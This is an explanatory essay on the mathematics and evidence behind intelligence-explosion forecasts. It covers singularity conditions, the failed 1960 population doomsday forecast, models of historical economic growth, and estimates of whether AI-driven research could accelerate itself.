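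He expected the equations to fail near the singularity. He thought the most critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. Until then, that had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

His model also assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how economists relax this assumption. In a model that goes back to the economist Charles Jones, the yearly gain in technology A is proportional to L<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>, where L is the number of researchers. λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. β is positive if each discovery makes the next one harder, and then growth with a fixed number of human researchers is slower than exponential.

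AI changes this because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If A measures that efficiency and computing power stays fixed, L is proportional to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so whether the feedback is strong enough depends on the returns to research, which can be measured. Ord notes that such an "explosion" means more AI labour, not more intelligent AI. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence.

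### Growth that accelerates forever without reaching infinity

When the yearly gain is a power of A, all superexponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. Suppose instead that the yearly gain is any function f(A), as long as it stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these small waits all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

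t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral is finite, the quantity reaches infinity on that date. If it isn't, there is no singularity, however fast the growth.

With f(A) = 0.03A² and a starting value of 1, the integral is 33.3 years, as before. With f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, although growth is superexponential. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. The second, third and fourth doublings therefore take roughly 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as long as the first, and so on, as in the never-infinite case in the first table.

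Suppose dA/dt = 0.03A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, and A starts at about 2.7, where its growth rate is 3%. A passes a million after 88 years and a trillion after 111. At a constant 3%, A would take 427 years to pass a million and 888 to pass a trillion.

Only a narrow range of functions lets growth accelerate without reaching infinity. If A grows at a rate of A log A, it stays finite at every date, but at a rate of A(log A)<sup>1.01</sup> it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks the A log A rate could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A. He adds that duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of this range.

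In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use the same integral, known as the Osgood condition, to test whether limits on data centres could rule out a singularity. In their model, better algorithms speed up improvement directly, and more capable AI also brings in more computing power, data and energy. A cap on electricity or bandwidth cuts off these extra resources. If algorithms alone give an exponent of 1 or less, the cap rules out a singularity. If they give an exponent above 1, the equations lead to a singularity even with resources frozen.

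### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

An AI system has to exist before it can help build a better one, so AI development speeds itself up in steps. Differential equations leave out this delay, because they treat every tiny improvement as immediately speeding up the next. Ord compares the process to the howl that starts when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, and he calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI development, a step may last months or years.

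Growth with a fixed generation time cannot produce a singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if each generation adds A² to a quantity A, a rule that leads to infinity by a finite date when growth is continuous. Starting from 10, the quantity grows to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million.

Ord proves that a stepwise process like this reaches a singularity only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition. The total gain must also grow without limit. Exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shrink too slowly to meet the Zeno condition, but times of 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, where n is the generation number, shrink fast enough.

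We can't tell much about how fast a process grows from whether it has a singularity, as two examples based on Ord's show. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. This process never reaches a singularity, but if A starts at 1, it passes 10<sup>600</sup> in just over two years. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches infinity after about a century, but A has gained only about 70 after fifty years and about 460 with a year to go.

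A shrinking doubling time is not enough to satisfy the Zeno condition. If each trip takes a year but multiplies A by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. In Solomonoff's process, by contrast, faster computers shorten the research cycle, so the process can still reach infinity when improvements arrive in steps, provided nothing stops the cycle from getting shorter.

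### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks something would almost certainly stop the loop from getting ever shorter. He expects the slower steps in AI development to have a minimum duration, and the gains from repeating only the quickest steps to run out soon. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, the shape of growth depends on how much each pass increases A. If every pass multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, though perhaps extremely fast.

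In the earlier example, doublings last two years, one year, six months and so on, and A becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, A instead grows 32-fold in about four years and then doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. It passes a million times its starting level after slightly more than five years.

The floor also changes the effect of headroom. In the r = 2 example, a higher ceiling raised the peak speed and left the date almost unchanged. Here the floor fixes the peak speed, and a higher ceiling lengthens the fast period. Raising the ceiling from a million to a trillion adds 20 months.

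Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases if each trip keeps improving AI by a similar factor:

- AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
- As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes superexponential.
- When the generation time can fall no further, growth continues as a much faster exponential.
- Capability then approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S.

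Ord lists several reasons an intelligence explosion might stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, where people often assume it would end. Silicon chips may turn out to be far worse than the best possible hardware, and neural networks far worse than the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has written down, or a growing system may become too complex to improve further. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, some well below what physics allows.

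### Why measurements cannot settle whether an explosion is under way

It would be useful to detect an explosion early by measuring whether each gain in capability speeds up the next more than proportionally. Economists call the percentage speed-up divided by the percentage gain an elasticity, and it is r in the equation at the start. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating it from records of power use, bandwidth and test scores, and promise to replace speculation with "checkable facts".

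Ord argues that no such measurement can decide the matter, because whether the integral is finite depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and data cover only the levels reached so far. An elasticity below 1 today could still rise enough later to make the integral finite. Jafari and colleagues' theorems also depend on assumptions about higher levels. They prove a singularity only if the elasticity stays sufficiently far above 1 at all higher levels, and they rule one out only if it stays at or below 1. Kendiukhov similarly points out that while humans still do the engineering, an exponential trend in the data is compatible with any assumption about what happens once AI takes over, because a free constant can always be chosen to make the equation match.

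Rough measurements of AI capability also make it hard to tell whether growth will lead to an explosion, because the processes on either side of the border can be almost identical, as with exponents of 1 and 1.01. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

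Whether growth counts as superexponential can also depend on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A singularity depends less on the choice of measure, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

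Some measures can even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system makes mistakes less and less often and finally stops making any, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100%. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon published by the research group METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested, but the system might still lack other abilities that people have.

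### A tenfold speed-up

Ord thinks a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research might be dangerous even though it wouldn't change the shape of the growth curve. In the logistic example with a ceiling of a million, growth would reach the halfway point in 46 years instead of 460, but the percentage growth rate wouldn't rise as growth proceeded.

One of his concerns is that safety research, discussion inside companies and public understanding might not keep pace with AI capabilities. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, giving society fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A company three months behind the leader would trail by what used to be two and a half years of progress, making the leader more likely to win outright.

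## What the record of world population and output shows

World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, according to Johansen and Sornette. It passed one billion in 1804, two billion 123 years later in 1927, and four billion 47 years after that in 1974. Growth was superexponential for centuries, long enough for people to fit curves to it and make forecasts that can now be checked. The acceleration then stopped, and the next doubling, to eight billion in 2022, took 48 years.

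### Infinity on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this formula to them:

N = K/(t<sub>0</sub> − t)<sup>k</sup>

N is the population in year t, and t<sub>0</sub> is the date at which it becomes infinite. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99 and t<sub>0</sub> at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That date is in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. Because k is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

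Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. The formula does much worse when extended into the past, placing the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Von Foerster and colleagues explained the curve by contrasting people with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The flies compete for food, so crowding slows their growth and their numbers follow an S-curve. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then have better technology and living conditions, and grow faster. Food supply had always kept up with population, and von Foerster and colleagues expected that to continue. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren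 would not starve but "be squeezed to death". Their formula gives one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the moment when population becomes infinite.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady. This would have required halving the 1960 birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family.

### More people, more ideas

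The economist Michael Kremer turned the vague idea of a coalition into a precise model in 1993. As Johansen and Sornette set it out, the model has three assumptions:

- Income per person stays at subsistence level, because any extra output supports extra people instead of making everyone richer.
- Output is proportional to (AL)<sup>1−α</sup>, where A is technology, L is population and α lies between 0 and 1. With the same technology, twice as many people therefore produce less than twice as much.
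- Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, dA/dt = BLA, where B is a constant. More people make more discoveries, and everyone can use them.

Output per person is then proportional to A<sup>1−α</sup>/L<sup>α</sup>. For this to stay constant, population has to rise along with technology, and its percentage growth rate must be (1−α)/α times that of technology. This gives

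dL/dt = ((1−α)/α)BL²

which is the hyperbolic equation with r = 2 from the previous section. It implies that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer compared this with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that it roughly held.

The model also implies that when oceans separated the world's peoples, technology should have advanced faster in regions with more people. This fits the historical record, in which Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. But these are only four cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

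In Kremer's loop, more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The last step assumes that families raise more children when they are better off.

### How the forecast failed

For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, about halfway to the doomsday date, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. The table compares the formula with what happened.

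| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6.0 billion | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8.0 billion | 23% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion | infinite |

The population growth rate stopped rising long before the total fell behind the formula's forecast. In the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* series, growth stays between 2.0% and 2.1% a year from 1962 to 1972, though other estimates put the peak as high as 2.3%, in 1963. The formula required only 1.5% to 1.8% in those years, so the population pulled further ahead of the forecast. Judged by totals alone, the forecast would have seemed to be doing well for about thirty years after the growth rate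 stopped rising.

Demographers call this pattern the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, especially among children, and the population surges because births stay high. Later, families have fewer children and growth slows. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the surge came mostly from better nutrition, sanitation and medicine, which kept more children alive. This could happen only once, because child mortality has little further to fall when nearly all children survive.

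Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, makes the same point in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He adds that biology would have stopped hyperbolic growth anyway, because women can have only so many children. For the population to grow by 23% in 2022, as the formula required, almost every woman of childbearing age would have had to give birth that year. This limit on the rate of growth would have applied long before people ran out of room.

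Births did not come near that limit. The demographer Frank Swiaczny says in the Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* that the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. Education, paid work for women, contraception and the move to cities all contributed. Ediev points to surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children, so humanity already had a peoplo-stat. The historian Alan MacEachern notes in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is roughly the cut von Foerster and colleagues asked for. China and India used coercion to reduce births, but Spears thinks births would probably have fallen without it.

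Ediev still believes the formula may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the same article, thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a permanent law. He extends the warning to AI, where current progress may be real and important without accelerating forever.

### A later date, and a peak instead of infinity

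Johansen and Sornette arrived at a later date using United Nations (UN) population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output, and stock-market indices. A simple curve fitted to the population figures put the singularity in 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, as happens near some singularities in physics. This cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most of them with a few of the earliest or latest points removed, and seven gave dates within ten years of 2052. A separate fit to the Dow Jones index since 1790 gave 2053.

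The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better and the population series has few points. Johansen and Sornette also mention that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model, so the compilers may have introduced part of the smoothness.

By 2001 they knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970, and they took this as a sign that growth was already leaving the path towards a singularity. A spinning coin wobbles faster as it settles, and in theory would wobble infinitely fast, but friction stops it first. They argued that humanity had similarly entered the transition about 80 years before the calculated date, a short time compared with two thousand years of acceleration.

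That is a reasonable way to think about singularities, but it makes the forecast difficult to refute, since both faster and slower growth can be taken as support for it. Population growth did enter a new regime around 1970, but the slowdown is not evidence for 2052 in particular.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, replaced the singularity with a peak. He plotted the inverse of the population, 1/N, against time. This turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero, so departures from hyperbolic growth are easy to see.

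It holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially but very slowly, increasing 2.7-fold every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700, and if it had continued in the same way there would now be only 0.8 billion people. Around 1700 the yearly increase quadrupled, and the line began on a course that would reach zero in 2030. Yakovenko credits fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population for the next three centuries. The timing fits, but two quantities that accelerate over the same period will look closely related whatever the cause.

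Since 2000 the data have curved away from the line. Yakovenko therefore uses a formula in which 1/N comes close to zero and then turns back:

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

C is 263 billion when time is measured in years. In this formula, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. It never grows faster than about 1.6% a year, and at that rate it would take 64 years to grow 2.7-fold. Yakovenko compares those 64 years to a human lifespan and thinks growth cannot get much faster. This limit is odd, since the real growth rate stayed above 2% for a decade.

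World population may already have passed 8.23 billion, the peak of Yakovenko's curve. The World Bank's figure for 2024, on Trading Economics' *World* page, is 8.142 billion. The world adds about 70 million people a year, according to Worldometer's *World Population*, so the World Bank's count should have passed the peak in the second half of 2025. The UN estimate was about 8.3 billion by July 2026, but Yakovenko warned that his curve fits the World Bank's data and not necessarily the UN's. The counts do differ, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2025) gives only 8.1 billion for 2025.

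The growth rate is a better test because it depends less on the choice of population count. Yakovenko's formula gives population growth of just under 0.5% for 2025, but Worldometer's figure is about 0.85%.

World population will probably peak, but later and higher than Yakovenko's formula predicts. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. According to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 and think world fertility has probably now fallen below the level needed to replace each generation. Yakovenko allows for a delay of a decade or two, but even 2056 would be 26 years late.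 His formula ignores people's ages. Swiaczny explains that population is still rising because the large generations born earlier are now having children, even if each family is small.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Population growth stopped accelerating, but output growth might still accelerate, since people who have fewer children can spend more on research and machines. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, therefore studied the value of everything the world produces in a year. Karnofsky draws on this work when he lists an explosion in growth among the ways the present growth pattern could end.

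Roodman's figures for world output start at 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE and end at 73.6 trillion dollars in 2019, at 1990 prices. The first figure is four million people multiplied by 400 dollars each, an estimate of bare subsistence.

Roodman modeled the ups and downs of history as random shocks with lasting effects, so that a plague in one century also reduces output in later centuries. Earlier curve-fitters had treated them as noise around a smooth line. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, he estimates a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way.

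The model gives a chance of only one in 10<sup>69</sup> that output never explodes. This figure deserves little weight because the calculation includes random variation but assumes that the fitted model is right.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Using data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 5% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, even when the model was fitted to data that included the earlier growth. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. On the trend line behind the 2047 date, output reaches 500 trillion dollars in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with the usual few percent.

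The feedback in the model has a basis in economics. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. In the next generation, reinvestment adds four units to each input, raising each from two to six, and output rises to 36. Another generation would raise it to 1,764.

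Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed pace, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Roodman finds that assumption hard to believe because richer societies spend more on research. In his models, growth can explode even if ideas are getting harder to find.

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, and takes the model's infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that will eventually matter. One omission may be the time inventions take to spread, since the equations assume they spread instantly. Another may be natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, output in the model exploded, exhausted the stock and collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up, plunge or do both. If there is another explosion, he thinks AI is the most likely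 cause.

### One accelerating curve, or a series of jumps

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different account of the same history in 2000. As Johansen and Sornette describe it, world output is the sum of three exponentials, which he identified with hunting, farming and industry. Each era's growth was more than a hundred times faster than the last. On this view, output grew at a constant rate within each era and accelerated only during the two fairly brief transitions between them.

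The two accounts lead to very different forecasts. A single hyperbolic curve implies a date at which output would become infinite, and growth should already be speeding up as that date approaches. Under Hanson's account, growth could remain at its present rate until a new era begins, and two past transitions are far too few to predict when that will be. The change could also be more abrupt. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and if growth in a fourth era were a hundred times faster, output would double about every ten weeks.

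Roodman's tests give Hanson some support. Growth was too fast in the nineteenth century, and has been too slow and steady since 1990, to fit a smooth curve with random shocks. One would expect both results if growth jumped and then held a constant rate. Yakovenko also finds a sharp break in population growth around 1700. But when Hanson plotted output against the time left until 2050, he also got a fairly straight line, with wiggles at the transitions. The agricultural and industrial revolutions can therefore be treated as the main events or as deviations from a smooth trend, depending on which curve one starts from.

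The data from the distant past aren't good enough to settle the matter. Roodman's first two figures are 5,000 years apart, so they cannot show whether farming brought a sudden jump or a slow rise. For the period before 1800, when most people lived near subsistence, researchers mostly estimate output by multiplying estimated population by a low income, so the two series are hardly independent evidence. The population figures are also partly guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose numbers many researchers use, admitted half-jokingly that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

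### What the acceleration did, and what ended it

Although von Foerster's prediction failed and no quantity came near infinity, the world changed drastically within a few generations. By Roodman's figures, output grew about 460-fold in the nearly 12,000 years before 1820, and then a hundredfold in the next two centuries. The world's population quadrupled between 1927 and 2022.

The acceleration in population also ended far below any physical ceiling, including the one set by waste heat. A shortage of food does not explain the fall in births either, since many of the countries with shrinking populations are among the richest. The last step of Kremer's loop stopped holding when people with more to spend stopped having more children. No one could have predicted this from the amount of sunlight reaching Earth or from two thousand years of population figures.

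Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was "cancelled". Until then, extra output had led to more people, some of whom became researchers. When population growth slowed, the Industrial Revolution's machines could make up for some of the missing labour, but the supply of researchers no longer grew as it had. Alexander suggests that AI might restore this feedback loop, because money could then buy researchers directly, without population growth.

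## Whether AI research could speed itself up, and how far it could go

AI companies already get some of their research labour in the way Alexander suggests. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its Claude models had written 80% of the code the company adopted. But using AI to improve AI doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Better AI adds research labour, while each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

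### The loop and its threshold

The loop starts when AI systems, alone or with people, do research that produces better software, such as more efficient training methods, better data or better tools. Developers use this software to build AI that is more capable or cheaper to run, so the same computers can do more research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the strength of this effect the recursive gain. The growing difficulty of finding further improvements works against it, as does the loop's generation time, which is how long each cycle takes. People can stay in the loop without weakening it much if they check and use the AI's contributions quickly.

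Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a future in which AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research:

ρ = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of all research effort to date

This ratio is written here as ρ because their symbol for it, r, already stands for the exponent in the growth equations. If ρ is 1, software becomes twice as efficient each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, so twice as many AI researchers can run on the same computers. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but the workforce is also twice as large, so it takes just as long and growth is exponential. If ρ is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If ρ is below 1, progress slows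 down. In the Jones model described earlier, ρ equals λ/β, so ρ is above 1 when λ is larger than β.

Researchers estimate ρ by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of people in each field, looked at several areas of computing, and concluded that ρ is probably above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and compares it with several other estimates. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies if researchers never duplicate each other's work.

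| What improved | Estimate of ρ | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| AI on a fixed set of tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Image recognition, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Image recognition, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

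Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Even that range may be too high for this purpose, because the computing power available for experiments was growing quickly while people made these improvements, and that growth may explain some of them. An explosion on a fixed stock of computers would not have that growth. Eth and Davidson treat this as a major obstacle, along with the months it can take to train a new system. They still think an explosion is possible, because better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

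### More AI researchers, or better ones

Treating research effort as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given computer can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything back. With a fixed number of human researchers, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

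(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's preferred value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If every task is indispensable, σ is zero and the limits fall to twofold and tenfold.

If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits its speed.

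For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI can do on a given amount of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce grows almost 2.4-fold. These rates give the return of 1.07 in the table, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

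Because the inputs are highly uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and in another 37% only the efficiency condition failed. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from old and noisy data. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so its conditions are necessary but may not be enough.

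### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Besides his argument about the burden of proof, Thorstad gives specific reasons in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to expect fast growth to end early. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

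The threshold already allows for this, since ρ measures how much extra research each doubling needs. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers grew, and AI might make that number grow much faster. But the historical evidence does support Thorstad on one point, which is that steady progress has required an ever larger research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. An explosion would therefore need AI to supply the extra labour.

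Thorstad also argues that a process with several essential parts can't go faster for long than its slowest part allows. Cunningham and colleagues agree, and show how this limit could reduce an acceleration to a brief burst of growth. Suppose half the computation an AI system needs goes to a process that AI is good at improving, and half to one that it isn't. Even if AI eliminated the computation needed for the first process, total efficiency would only double. The part that AI can improve is also sometimes near its own limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

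Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. Ord pointed out that the chess rating scale is itself logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues' model offers a more general answer, because the strength of its feedback loop doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a different scale makes capability rise twice as fast with better software, each point of capability adds half as much to research, and the two changes cancel. Linear progress on a test is therefore compatible with a loop above or below the threshold. Thorstad's argument from physical limits depends on how much room for growth remains, and the available estimates suggest there is a lot.

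These replies weaken Thorstad's case that an explosion is unlikely, but they don't show that one is likely. That depends on how strong the loop is.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if a company stopped adding people and computing power. It requires that

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

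Both responses are elasticities, like the exponent r in the growth equations. The first factor is again ρ, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1 because software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score, and estimate 6.5 from how scores rise with training computing power. The second factor must then be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must add at least about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, 4.8, differ by one point.

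There is almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16 points separating Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points, though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period, but they expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the past average may understate what the next model will add.

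The assumption that ρ is 1 could be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower return.

Money can strengthen the loop. Better AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues worked out when such connected loops produce self-sustaining acceleration. They use a matrix that records how strongly growth in each input speeds up every other input. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of its overall amplifying power, exceeds 1. In the version Cunningham and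 colleagues use, this means the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. Their figures put the research loop at about 0.56, so the financial loops would have to add more than about 0.44. The financial loops are slower because companies have to build the chips and data centres.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion, thinks the shortfall is much larger. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of less than two. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but doubts that even this would overcome diminishing returns without a conceptual breakthrough.

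He also points out that AI does much better on tests than in real research. OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026 show that its models could complete research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Anthropic's data show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them alone. These results are good evidence that research automation was far from complete, but weaker evidence about the loop's strength, because AI that needs human direction can still make the people directing it much faster.

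### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying data that outsiders rarely see, including test scores for unreleased models, spending on AI agents and records of how much staff work AI contributed to. They also held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length.

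After October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

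METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An invention like that can speed up progress even if AI is not speeding up AI research.

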